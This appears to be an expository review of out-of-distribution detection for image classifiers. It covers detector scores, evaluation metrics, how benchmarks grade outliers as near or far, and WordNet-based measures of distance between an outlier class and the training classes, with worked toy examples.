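# Graded notions of distance for out-of-distribution detection in image classification

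## Detecting images of classes a classifier was not trained on

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes from its training data, with no option for "none of these". A network trained on ten kinds of domestic animal will label a photograph of a truck as one of the ten, sometimes with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging such images before anyone relies on the label. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driving system that should warn the driver and hand over control when it encounters something absent from its training data.

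The in-distribution (ID) classes are those in the training labels, and any other class is an outlier class. Some outlier classes are much harder to detect than others. For example, a wolf is easier to mistake for a dog than a truck is. Researchers therefore grade outliers by their distance from the ID classes and test detectors at more than one distance. They usually grade coarsely, choosing whole datasets as near or far outliers, but some rank individual classes by their distance in WordNet, a taxonomy of word meanings.

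### Scores and thresholds

A detector computes a single number for each image x, the detector score s(x), and compares it with a threshold τ. By the usual convention, a high score means that the image resembles the training data, so the detector accepts the image as ID if s(x) ≥ τ and flags it as OOD if s(x) < τ. Many detectors use an already trained classifier without changing its weights.

The standard example is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a detector score. A classifier with K classes ends in K raw numbers, the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

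p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)),

and the MSP is the largest of these. With three classes, logits of 5, 2 and 1 give an MSP of 0.94, while logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 give 0.51. A threshold of 0.8 would keep the first image and flag the second.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is a poor measure of confidence if taken at face value. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. The MSP still separated noise from digits fairly well, because detection depends only on the order of the scores and real digits tended to score even higher. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) still describes the MSP as a widely used baseline.

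Detectors fall into two main families, output-based and feature-based. Output-based detectors, such as the maximum softmax probability (MSP), use the logits or the probabilities computed from them. Feature-based detectors measure how far an image's internal representation, usually the activations just before the logits, lies from those of the training images.

### Measuring a detector

In this invented example, the animal classifier above gives these MSP scores to five images of its own classes and four images of outlier classes.

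| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID images | 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 |
| Outlier images | wolf 0.92, fox 0.70, teapot 0.55, truck 0.40 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID image gets a higher score than a random outlier image. The five ID images and four outliers form 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. Two ID images score higher than the wolf, four score higher than the fox, and all five score higher than the teapot and the truck. The ID image therefore scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 80%. A detector that scored images at random would get 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but anyone who deploys a detector still has to choose a threshold.

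The false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR@95) does fix a threshold. ID images count as the positives here, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector accepts. The threshold is lowered until at least 95% of ID images pass, and the FPR@95 is the share of outliers that also pass, so lower is better. With only five ID images, all five must pass, since four would be 80%, and the threshold is therefore 0.60. The wolf and the fox also pass, so the rate is 2 of 4, or 50%. The measure depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images. If the last one had scored 0.75 instead of 0.60, the FPR@95 would halve to 25%, while the AUROC would rise only to 85%.

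Real detectors can come close to chance on outliers that a person would easily spot. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and then used its features to detect dogs. A standard feature-based score reached an AUROC of 53.7%. They argue that dogs and cats overlap in the network's features because the training task did not reward it for learning what separates them. They draw the strong conclusion that a classifier trained only on ID classes cannot be expected to identify outliers, though they grant that such detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. They extend the argument to outliers that look unlike the ID classes. A cat-dog classifier may confidently label an airplane as one of its classes if the airplane shares the features the network uses to tell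 cats from dogs. Distance from the ID classes may make detection easier on average, but on this argument it does not guarantee that a detector will catch a particular outlier class.

### Semantic and covariate shift

An image can differ from the training data in what it shows or in how it looks. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, illustrate both with a vehicle's perception system trained on cars in daylight. A bicycle is a semantic shift because its class is new, while a car at night is a covariate shift because the class is familiar but the image looks different. If x is the image and y is its label, covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y|x). Under semantic shift, the test labels do not overlap with the training labels.

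Most work on OOD detection aims to flag only semantic shift. A car at night still counts as ID, because the classifier ought to label it correctly. But in medical imaging, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues point out, a cautious user may want the system to reject any image that departs from the training data, even if the shift isn't semantic.

Detectors do not distinguish very well between new classes and other changes in the images. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, took a training-set photograph of an ostrich that each of four detectors scored as more in-distribution than 99% of their outlier images. When they zoomed in slightly, the classifier still labelled it an ostrich with 98% confidence, and by MSP it still ranked above 95.3% of the outliers. Under ViM, a newer score that combines features and logits, it ranked above only 61.6%. A detector this sensitive to framing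 can do well on a benchmark whose outliers come from a different photo collection without responding much to the new classes. The common division of outliers into near and far often mixes the two kinds of change in this way.

### New classes, mistakes and open-set recognition

The goal so far has been to detect new classes. But a classifier also mislabels images of classes it was trained on, and users who care about safety have reason to want those errors flagged too. This second goal is called failure detection. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2016) treated errors and outliers as separate problems but used the MSP to score both. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that research on misclassification, OOD detection and classifiers that can abstain shares the goal of catching failures, and proposes a common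 test for it.

A related task, open-set recognition, requires a classifier to label images of known classes correctly and to reject images of unknown ones. The three tasks differ mainly in what they require when the classifier mislabels an image of a known class.

| Image | New-class detection | Failure detection | Open-set recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class, labelled correctly | accept | accept | accept |
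| Known class, labelled wrongly | accept | flag | accept, but count a classification error |
| Outlier class | flag | flag | flag |

The ranking of two detection methods can reverse because of the ID images that the classifier gets wrong. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared the MSP with the maximum logit, the largest raw output before the softmax, across 13 convolutional networks. The maximum logit was slightly better at detecting new classes, with an AUROC of 80.5% against 79.8% for the MSP, but worse at detecting failures (84.1% against 86.9%). They traced the reversal to the misclassified ID images. The maximum logit gave these images higher scores, which separated them better from outliers (61.8% against 54.7%) but worse from correctly labelled images (77.7% against 86.4%). Both methods separated correctly labelled images from outliers almost equally well. The maximum logit's gain in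 new-class detection therefore came from giving the classifier's mistakes higher scores, which is undesirable for a user who wants to detect failures.

More recently, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, gave each goal its own score. They accept an image only if both its OOD score and a score for whether its label is right pass their thresholds. They also show that evaluating the two goals separately can mislead. Of two networks trained on the same 100 classes, the one trained with CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another, was better at detecting handwritten digits as outliers but worse at ranking its own errors, so a user could not choose between the networks from either result alone.

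Open-set recognition and new-class detection are much closer to each other. Yang, Zhou and colleagues regard them as the same problem with different testing customs. Open-set researchers split one dataset by class, train on one part and use the rest as outliers, and they discourage extra training data. OOD researchers keep a whole dataset as ID and take outliers from other datasets. In *OpenOOD*, a benchmark and code library, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote that the gap was shrinking as OOD work turned to harder outliers. Wang, Vaze and Han then tested methods from both fields on both sets of benchmarks and found that methods that did well on one were likely to do well on the other. The open-set custom is clearly better for studying distance between classes, because outliers from the same dataset usually differ from the training images only in class.

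### WordNet and the ImageNet collections

ImageNet makes such a split possible on a large scale. Its labels come from WordNet, a lexical database in which each node stands for one meaning and links show which meanings are kinds of others. Ice cream is a kind of frozen dessert, so "frozen dessert" is a hypernym (a more general term) of "ice cream", and "ice cream" is its hyponym. Nodes directly under the same parent are sisters, such as "microwave", "oven" and "coffee maker" under "kitchen appliance".

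ImageNet-21K, the full collection, holds images for about 21,000 WordNet nodes, and ImageNet-1K, the usual training set, covers 1,000 of them. Training a classifier on ImageNet-1K leaves some 20,000 other classes as candidate outliers. Each is in the same WordNet tree as the ID classes, so a researcher can compute its distance from them. The images also went through the same collection process, which limits covariate shift. Small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no such explicit taxonomy, and Wang, Vaze and Han consider them poorly suited to defining semantic shift for that reason.

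Some of the remaining classes are unsuitable as outliers because their images may contain ID objects, a problem called contamination. For example, an image labelled "frozen dessert" may well show ice cream, which is an ID class, so a detector that accepts it has made no mistake. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky began selecting outliers from ImageNet-21K by removing every hypernym and hyponym of an ID class.

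### What one average hides

In the invented example, the overall AUROC of 80% averages two different results. For the outliers close to domestic animals, the wolf and the fox, the detector ranks 6 of 10 comparisons with ID images correctly, an AUROC of 60%. For the distant outliers, the teapot and the truck, it ranks all 10 correctly, an AUROC of 100%. The FPR@95 of 50% likewise averages 100% for the two wild animals and zero for the two objects. A second detector that scored all four outliers between 0.60 and 0.80 would also have an overall AUROC of 80%, but with 80% in each group. Someone who expects wolves should prefer the second detector, although the overall AUROC does not distinguish the two.

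The overall figure also depends on who assembled the test. When all outliers go into one pool, the AUROC is a weighted mean of the group values,

AUROC = w₁ · AUROC₁ + w₂ · AUROC₂ + …,

where each weight w is that group's share of the outlier images. If nine in ten outliers were teapots and trucks, the first detector would score 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 100% = 96% without having improved at anything.

Published results show the same effect on a smaller scale. Wang, Vaze and Han used an Easy and a Hard group of outlier classes from ImageNet-21K, with the Hard classes closer in meaning to the ID classes. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 80.3% on Easy and 75.1% on Hard. ODIN, an older score that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the image, had 74.6% and 75.3%. ODIN's average over both groups is almost three points lower, but the two scores perform about equally on Hard, where ODIN did no worse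 than on Easy. Which outliers are difficult also depends partly on the model. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that classifiers built on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, were generally stronger on far outliers, while a conventional classifier had the potential to do well on near ones.

In the newest of these results, from two-threshold tests in 2026, Li and colleagues found that adding a specialised OOD score to the MSP helped clearly when the outliers were far from the training data but only marginally when they were near. Averaging the near and far results would have shown a moderate gain and hidden this difference, which is a practical reason to grade outliers by distance.

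## Near and far outliers

The coarsest grading divides outliers into near and far, and most benchmarks use only these two levels. Authors often define the levels differently. Some use image style, some use appearance and meaning together, some use how similar the classes are, and some use how poorly detectors perform. The same outlier set can therefore be near in one paper and far in another.

### Conflicting definitions

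Yang and colleagues based the groups in OpenOOD (2022) on semantic and covariate shift. Near outliers differ from the ID images only in semantics, while far outliers also have an obvious covariate shift. The similarity of the classes does not affect the grouping. With the handwritten digits of MNIST as ID data, the near group consists of notMNIST, which shows letters in many typefaces, and FashionMNIST, which shows greyscale clothing, because both share the digits' background style. Colour photographs of cars count as far, although shirts are hardly closer in meaning to digits than cars are.

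*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2023) criticizes earlier papers for using "near" and "far" only to describe how difficult a detection task was, with no measure of nearness that was independent of the model. It defines near outliers as images that look like the training images but differ in meaning, and far outliers as images that differ in both appearance and meaning. Images that look different but keep their meaning, such as a blurred photo of a dog, form a separate group called "shifted".

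To generate near outliers, they turned appearance and meaning into numbers. For appearance they used LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in a pretrained network. For meaning they used the disagreement among T classifiers trained on the ID classes,

I(x) ≈ H(p̄) − (H(p₁) + … + H(p_T)) / T,

where p_t holds the class probabilities from classifier t, p̄ is their average, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. If one of two classifiers is certain of "cat" and the other of "truck", the average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, each classifier's own entropy is zero, and I is 0.69. If both hesitate evenly between the two classes, I is zero.

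An image generator trained to keep LPIPS low and I high produced scrambled patches of familiar objects, with nothing recognisable in them. Using the MSP, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet reached an AUROC of 75.7% on these images, 90.8% on OpenImage-O (ordinary photographs of other classes) and 59.8% on Species (photographs of unfamiliar organisms). The generated images were therefore not the hardest in the test, although they were built to be near.

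A third definition depends only on how close the classes are in meaning, regardless of how the photographs look. The Hard group that Wang, Vaze and Han used is an example. The table applies the three definitions to outliers for CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. CIFAR-100 has 100 other classes from the same photo collection, SVHN contains images of house numbers, and Textures contains close-ups grouped by descriptions of their pattern.

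| Outliers for CIFAR-10 | Covariate shift decides | Appearance and meaning decide | Class similarity decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | near | near | mixed: pickup trucks near, apples far |
| Only the mountains in CIFAR-100 | near | probably far | far |
| CIFAR-100-C (CIFAR-100 with added noise, blur and so on) | far | far | mixed, as for the clean images |
| SVHN | far | far | far |
| Textures | far | far | unclear: the labels do not name objects |

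Some of these entries are judgements based on the definitions, since the published groups cover whole datasets rather than single classes like the mountains. SVHN is the only entry on which all three definitions clearly agree. The first two usually agree, but they can differ when a new class looks unlike every ID class even though the photographs come from the same source. Neither sets a cut-off between near and far. Mukhoti and colleagues checked their idea of appearance with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the image features of two datasets, and found CIFAR-100 closer to CIFAR-10 than SVHN is. This ranks the two datasets but does not set a boundary between near and far, which is one reason later work uses continuous scales.

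### Whole datasets as outliers

Treating an entire dataset as one kind of outlier drew criticism before most of these definitions existed. Researchers commonly trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on noise, scenes or house numbers. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, pointed out that low-level image statistics were enough to distinguish these from CIFAR-10. Even a second dataset of object photographs has quirks from how it was collected, so rising scores might only mean that detectors were getting better at recognising which dataset an image came from.

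They added that what counts as a semantic change depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that classifies objects should recognise the bed.

Their remedy was to split one dataset by class, as open-set researchers do, but to hold out each class in turn so that the result does not depend on a single split. They recommended this for CIFAR-10 and the similar STL-10. For harder cases they proposed five groups of ImageNet classes: 12 of hound dogs, 10 of cars, 9 of snakes, 6 of spiders and 6 of fungi. A detector trained on five kinds of spider might have to notice a black widow, which is a near outlier on all three definitions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) object in *OpenOOD v1.5*, an enlarged version of the 2022 benchmark, that splitting a single dataset leaves too few classes to represent real use.

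Whole outlier datasets can also be contaminated with ID classes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examined Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset often used as outliers for CIFAR-10. It includes six dog breeds and three kinds of cat, although dogs and cats are both CIFAR-10 classes. A detector therefore earned credit for rejecting a photograph of a dog merely because it came from another dataset. Yang and colleagues relabelled such classes as ID, then searched the remaining images for ID objects that the labels did not mention. These steps moved 1,207 of the 10,000 test images to the ID set. On the revised test, ODIN's AUROC fell from 99.8% to 88.8%, and its FPR@95 rose from 0.5% to 55.0%.

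Much of this collapse follows from the relabelling itself. Suppose a detector separates the two datasets perfectly and scores the 1,207 moved images like the rest of Tiny ImageNet. The ID set now has 11,207 images, so for 95% of them (10,647) to pass, the threshold has to drop until 647 of the moved images pass, or 54% of them. About 54% of the true outliers then pass too, which is almost exactly ODIN's new FPR@95. But the AUROC would fall only to about 95%, so something else must have made the revised test harder. Image processing is one candidate, since Zhang and colleagues note that an older resized copy of Tiny ImageNet had obvious artefacts that made detection trivial. Either way, ODIN had largely been detecting which dataset an image came from.

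### Which datasets count as near now

Many later papers use the near and far outlier groups from OpenOOD v1.5. The scores below are 2023 AUROCs for the maximum softmax probability (MSP), averaged over the datasets in each group.

| ID data | Near outliers | Far outliers | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 80.3% | 77.8% |
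| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 76.0% | 85.2% |

The CIFAR groups are based on image content. The near sets show particular objects, as CIFAR does, while the far sets show digits, textures or scenes. Zhang and colleagues considered ImageNet's 1,000 classes too diverse for a clear division by meaning, so they sorted its outlier sets by how well existing detectors did on them, even though the makers of SSB-hard had used WordNet to choose its classes. Mukhoti and colleagues had complained about this use of "near" and "far". It makes the ImageNet comparison partly circular, because far outliers are easier to detect there as a result of the easier sets being put in the far group.

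The change of rule moved iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and OpenImage-O from near to far. In the 2022 OpenOOD, the far sets for ImageNet were Textures, MNIST and SVHN. The move affects comparisons of near-OOD scores between the two versions. On the 2022 near group, a detector based on the nearest training images in feature space (KNN) scored 80.8%, compared with 69.3% for the MSP. On the 2023 near group, KNN scored 71.1% and the MSP 76.0%. Both versions used a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Differences in tuning may explain some of the reversal, but the two tests share no near dataset, so the lower 2023 score isn't evidence that KNN got worse at the same task.

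The near datasets are not always harder than the far ones either, and the order of difficulty depends on the detector. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the MSP does slightly better on the near group than on the far one, whereas ViM scores 75.0% on near and 81.7% on far.

By 2025 the definition no longer matched the groups. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues follow the 2022 rule, describing near outliers as semantic shift alone and far outliers as semantic plus covariate shift, but they test on the 2023 groups. They also add satellite photographs and textures as ID data, and use held-out classes from each dataset as its near outliers. Whether a dataset is near or far depends on the ID data. CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are far in both the satellite and texture tests, and textures are near when other textures are the ID data.

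The 2023 scores also show more progress on far outliers than on near ones. On ImageNet-1K, ASH, which simplifies a network's activations before computing a score, had 95.7% on far outliers and 78.2% on near ones. It beat the MSP by more than ten points on far outliers but only about two on near ones. The best near score in that comparison, 82.2%, came from combining ASH with AugMix, a way of varying the training images. Zhang and colleagues suspect that detection of near outliers lags partly because researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues have since claimed better overall results by averaging the predictions of an ordinary classifier and two classifiers built on CLIP.

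A high near score can also result from training on outliers similar to those in the test set. Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier on additional outlier images, raised the near score on CIFAR-100 to 88.3% but the far score only to 81.4%. Its training outliers came from ImageNet classes and resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test sets.

### Style or meaning

Consider two imaginary detectors, one that responds only to image style and one that responds only to class.

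| Test images | Style-only detector | Class-only detector |
|---|---|---|
| New class in the familiar style (near) | accepts them | flags them |
| New class in a new style (far) | flags them | flags them |
| Known class in a new style | flags them, wrongly | accepts them |

Both detectors score perfectly on far outliers, so telling which of the two a real detector resembles requires its score from one of the other rows. Ordinary benchmarks omit the last row.

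*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) counts covariate-shifted images of known classes as in-distribution (ID), so a detector loses points for flagging them. For a classifier trained on MNIST, the ID test images also include digits from other sources, including SVHN. SVHN's house numbers, which are far outliers for CIFAR-10, are ID here because they show the digits 0 to 9.

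They also built a detector close to the style-only one. It uses only the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which mostly reflect style, and fits a probability model to them. On the ordinary MNIST benchmark, its average AUROC on the far outliers was 99.96%, compared with 98.8% for the MSP. It also reached 99.8% on notMNIST, which is supposed to be near. The two datasets share a plain background but evidently still differ in style, so a test labeled near does not necessarily measure how well a detector recognizes differences in meaning.

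The opposite experiment supports the same conclusion. The proposed score, SEM, divides the style component out of a probability computed from the network's final features. On the ordinary benchmark, this greatly hurt its performance on Textures, where it scored 77.3%, compared with 99.3% for the MSP. A reader who saw only the far-OOD score would prefer the MSP, even though SEM was designed to respond to meaning.

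Adding the shifted digits lowered the MSP's AUROC on notMNIST from 88.8% to 32.5%. This is well below chance, so the detector usually scored letters as more ID-like than the ID images. SEM's AUROC was 96.7%. The size of the MSP's fall depends on the mixture of ID test images, 78% of which came from the two additional digit sets. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs of ImageNet classes to the ID side, and the MSP's AUROC also fell, from 76.0% to 60.8% on near outliers and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far ones.

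The cleanest evidence on style comes from the full-spectrum benchmark for CIFAR-10, which uses the same outlier classes twice. CIFAR-100 is a near set, and its corrupted copy, CIFAR-100-C, is a far set. The corruption did not change what the classes mean, but it raised the AUROC of the MSP from 70.2% to 74.1% and that of ODIN from 60.3% to 67.5%. For a feature-based detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how the training features vary, the corruption lowered the AUROC from 72.1% to 68.1%, so the far set was harder to detect than the near set.

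## Measuring distance between classes in a taxonomy

With a taxonomy, researchers can compute a separate distance for each outlier class instead of labeling a whole dataset near or far. A pairwise measure first compares the outlier class with each ID class, and an aggregation rule then reduces the results to one number. The invented tree below is small enough to work through both steps by hand.

- entity
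  - animal
    - dog
      - beagle (ID)
      - poodle (ID)
    - bird
      - robin (ID)
    - fish
  - artifact
    - instrument
      - stringed instrument
        - violin (ID)
        - viola

The classifier's training classes are beagle, poodle, robin and violin, and the outlier classes are fish and viola. The root of the taxonomy is entity, and the depth of a node is the number of links between it and the root, so fish has depth 2 and viola has depth 4. The lowest common ancestor (LCA) of two classes is the deepest node above both. For violin and viola it is stringed instrument, and for violin and beagle it is entity.

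### Counting links

The simplest measure is the length of the shortest path, which Rada, Mili and colleagues (1989), in *Development and application of a metric on semantic nets*, used to compare concepts. In a tree it equals

d(a, b) = depth(a) + depth(b) − 2 · depth(LCA).

Viola and violin are 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 links apart, and viola and beagle are 4 + 3 − 0 = 7 links apart. This distance is a metric in the mathematical sense because a class is at distance zero only from itself, the distance between two classes is the same in either order, and going through a third class is never shorter than going directly.

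Path length counts every link equally, but one link can mark a large or a small difference in meaning. In the toy tree, animal and artifact are two links apart, and so are beagle and poodle. Resnik's *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (1995) gives two examples from WordNet, where a single link separates "rabbit ears" from "television antenna" and "phytoplankton" from "living thing". Jiang and Conrath's *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy* (1997) adds that some parts of WordNet are much denser than others, with up to several hundred children under one parent in the plant section. It reports that path length matched human judgements well in a medical taxonomy but less well in WordNet, which covers a far broader range of subjects.

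One fix is to use the height of the LCA as the distance, since it reflects how general the LCA is. The height is the number of links from the LCA down to its deepest descendant. Stringed instrument and dog both have height 1, animal has height 2 and entity has height 4. Beagle and poodle are then at distance 1, and any animal and any artifact are at distance 4, which is much more sensible. But the height still counts links, and it depends on the deepest branch of the tree. Adding kinds of violin below violin would raise the height of entity, and so the distance between any animal and any artifact, to 5.

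Wu and Palmer, in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection* (1994), compared the depth of the common ancestor with the depth of the classes themselves. They needed a similarity between verbs for translating English into Chinese, and defined it as

sim(a, b) = 2N₃ / (N₁ + N₂ + 2N₃),

where N₁ and N₂ are the steps from the two concepts up to their common ancestor and N₃ is the number of steps from there to the root. If all three count links, this is 2 · depth(LCA) / (depth(a) + depth(b)). Beagle and poodle score 4/6 = 0.67, and animal and artifact score 0 because only the root is above both. (Wu and Palmer count nodes rather than links. If the root counts as one node, unrelated classes get a small positive score, such as 0.22 for viola and beagle.)

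Dividing by depth makes the same two links matter less when they lie deep in the tree. But viola and violin score 0.75, higher than beagle and poodle, only because the tree has an "instrument" level above the stringed instruments and no matching level above the dogs. The division helps only to the extent that depth reflects how specific a class is.

### Information content

Resnik replaced depth with probability. Let p(c) be the probability that a randomly encountered object belongs to class c or to any class below it. The information content of c is

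IC(c) = −log p(c).

The root has probability 1 and information content 0. Probability can only fall going down the tree, so information content can only rise. The probability changes a lot across a link to a much narrower class, and very little across a link to a class that covers nearly the same things. Resnik's similarity is the information content of the most informative class above both concepts. In Jiang and Conrath's example, that class is "vehicle" for "car" and "bicycle", which gives a similarity of 8.30. For "car" and "fork", the class is much higher in the tree, and the similarity is 3.53.

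Resnik estimated p from a million words of English text, counting each occurrence of "dime" as an occurrence of "coin" and of every concept above it as well. Researchers who work with images often count nodes instead. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of concepts under c by the number in the whole taxonomy to estimate p. In the toy tree of 13 nodes, animal covers 7 if each node also counts itself, so its information content is ln(13/7) = 0.62. Dog and stringed instrument cover 3 each, which gives 1.47, and each leaf (a class at the end of a branch) covers only itself, which gives ln(13) = 2.56.

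Resnik tested information content on 28 pairs of nouns that students had rated for similarity. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for path length and 0.90 for people who repeated the task. Using 1 − p instead of −log p lowered the correlation to 0.67. Both versions put the pairs in the same order, so the logarithm improved the spacing of the scores, not their ranking. Resnik also found that the logarithm of path length did better than information content on these pairs, though it did worse on a later, larger set. The 28-pair test is therefore weak evidence that information content is better than counting links for ranking outlier classes.

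Resnik's measure is also coarse. It depends only on the common ancestor, so beagle is exactly as similar to dog as it is to poodle. Jiang and Conrath corrected this by going back to paths and giving each link a length of its own, the difference in information content between child and parent. This equals −log of the probability that a member of the parent class belongs to the child class. Adding up the links between two classes gives

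d(a, b) = IC(a) + IC(b) − 2 · IC(LCA),

which is the formula for path length with information content in place of depth. The distance from beagle to dog is now 1.10 and from beagle to poodle 2.20. Their full version also shortens links deep in the tree and links under parents with many children, but image researchers generally use the simple one. On the noun pairs it reached a correlation of 0.83.

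It still goes wrong for very general classes. Animal and artifact are at distance 0.62 + 0.96 = 1.57, closer than beagle and poodle, because neither contains much information in which to differ. Lin, in *An Information-Theoretic Definition of Similarity* (1998), avoids this by taking a ratio. Lin started from assumptions about what any similarity should do, among them that identical things score 1 and things with nothing in common score 0, however different they are. The result is the information in what two things share divided by the information needed to describe both. In a taxonomy this becomes

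sim(a, b) = 2 · IC(LCA) / (IC(a) + IC(b)),

which is Wu and Palmer's formula with information content in place of depth. Viola and violin score 2 × 1.47 / (2.56 + 2.56) = 0.57. Fish and beagle meet at animal and score 0.24. Animal and artifact score 0.

The table gives all six measures for the toy tree. Path, height and Jiang-Conrath are distances, so a low number means the classes are close. The other three are similarities, so a high number means they are close.

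| Pair | Path | LCA height | Wu-Palmer | Resnik | Jiang-Conrath | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| viola, violin | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.47 | 2.20 | 0.57 |
| beagle, poodle | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.47 | 2.20 | 0.57 |
| fish, beagle | 3 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 3.89 | 0.24 |
| fish, violin | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5.13 | 0 |
| viola, beagle | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5.13 | 0 |
| animal, artifact | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.57 | 0 |

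In the first five rows, the three information measures put the pairs in the same order. They must do so when p comes from counting nodes and both classes are leaves, because all leaves then have the same information content and each measure varies only with the common ancestor. Since most outlier classes in use are leaves or close to it, the choice among Resnik, Jiang-Conrath and Lin probably matters less than the choice of how to combine the pairs.

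### From pairs to the whole training set

The outlier class has a distance to each of the four ID classes, or to each of a thousand for ImageNet-1K. Two rules for combining these distances into one are common, and both go back to Rada and colleagues. They defined the distance between two sets of concepts as the average path length over all pairs. According to Resnik, they used the minimum for concepts that consist of alternatives.

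For the Semantic Shift Benchmark, from which SSB-hard comes, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, added up the path lengths from each candidate class to all 1,000 ID classes and took a low total as a sign of a hard outlier. With a fixed set of ID classes, the sum ranks candidates exactly as the average does. Sariyildiz and colleagues instead used the highest Lin similarity to any ID class, which is equivalent to the minimum distance, for ImageNet-CoG, a benchmark of how well image features transfer to new classes.

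The two rules rank viola and fish differently on the toy tree. Viola is 2 links from violin and 7 from each of the other three ID classes, so its minimum is 2 and its sum is 23. Fish is 3 links from each of the three animals and 6 from violin, so its minimum is 3 and its sum is 15. Viola is the nearer outlier by the minimum, but fish is nearer by the sum, which would put viola in the easy group even though its sister class, violin, is in the training set.

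Changing the pairwise measure does not resolve the disagreement.

| Measure | Nearest ID class: viola | Nearest ID class: fish | Sum over ID classes: viola | Sum over ID classes: fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path (distance) | 2 | 3 | 23 | 15 |
| LCA height (distance) | 1 | 2 | 13 | 10 |
| Jiang-Conrath (distance) | 2.20 | 3.89 | 17.6 | 16.8 |
| Wu-Palmer (similarity) | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
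| Lin (similarity) | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Viola is closer in every row by its nearest ID class, and fish is closer in every row by the sum. But the gap shrinks considerably from path length to Jiang-Conrath, and the path formula explains why. Summed over N ID classes, it becomes

sum = N · depth(outlier) + (total depth of the ID classes) − 2 · (total depth of the common ancestors).

For viola this is 16 + 13 − 6 = 23, and for fish it is 8 + 13 − 6 = 15. The last two terms are the same for both, with viola's one close relative contributing as much as fish's three distant ones. The whole difference of 8 therefore comes from viola being two levels deeper. Under Jiang-Conrath, depth has no effect because both outliers are leaves with the same information content. The small remaining difference arises because three of the four ID classes are animals.

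Moving one link down the tree changes the sum by N − 2n, where n is the number of ID classes below the new node, because those n classes become one link closer and the other N − n become one link further away. The sum therefore falls only if more than half of the ID classes lie below the new node, which for ImageNet-1K means more than 500 classes. Below the last category that large, no further step reduces the sum, and the final step to an outlier leaf always adds 1,000. The lowest sums therefore belong to shallow classes attached near the broad middle of the taxonomy, whether or not they have a close relative in the training set.

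The results are also odd for two more outliers, terrier (a third breed under dog) and substance (a class directly under entity). The table also includes violin, although it is an ID class.

| Class | Minimum path | Sum of paths |
|---|---|---|
| violin (ID) | 0 | 21 |
| viola | 2 | 23 |
| terrier | 2 | 15 |
| fish | 3 | 15 |
| substance | 4 | 17 |

Terrier and fish are equally far from the training set by summed distance, although the classifier was trained on two breeds of dog and no fish. Substance shares no ancestor with the training classes except the root, yet it counts as nearer than viola. Even violin, a training class, is further from the training set than fish is. The toy tree exaggerates these effects because it has so few classes, but the same arithmetic applies with any number of classes.

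The minimum also ignores how many sisters a class has in the training set. It treats terrier and viola alike, although terrier has two and viola has one. Whether more sisters make an outlier harder to detect isn't obvious. If the classifier assigns equal probability to beagle and poodle for an image of a terrier, the maximum softmax probability is about 0.5, which a threshold could catch. For a viola, it may assign nearly all the probability to violin, which the same threshold might miss.

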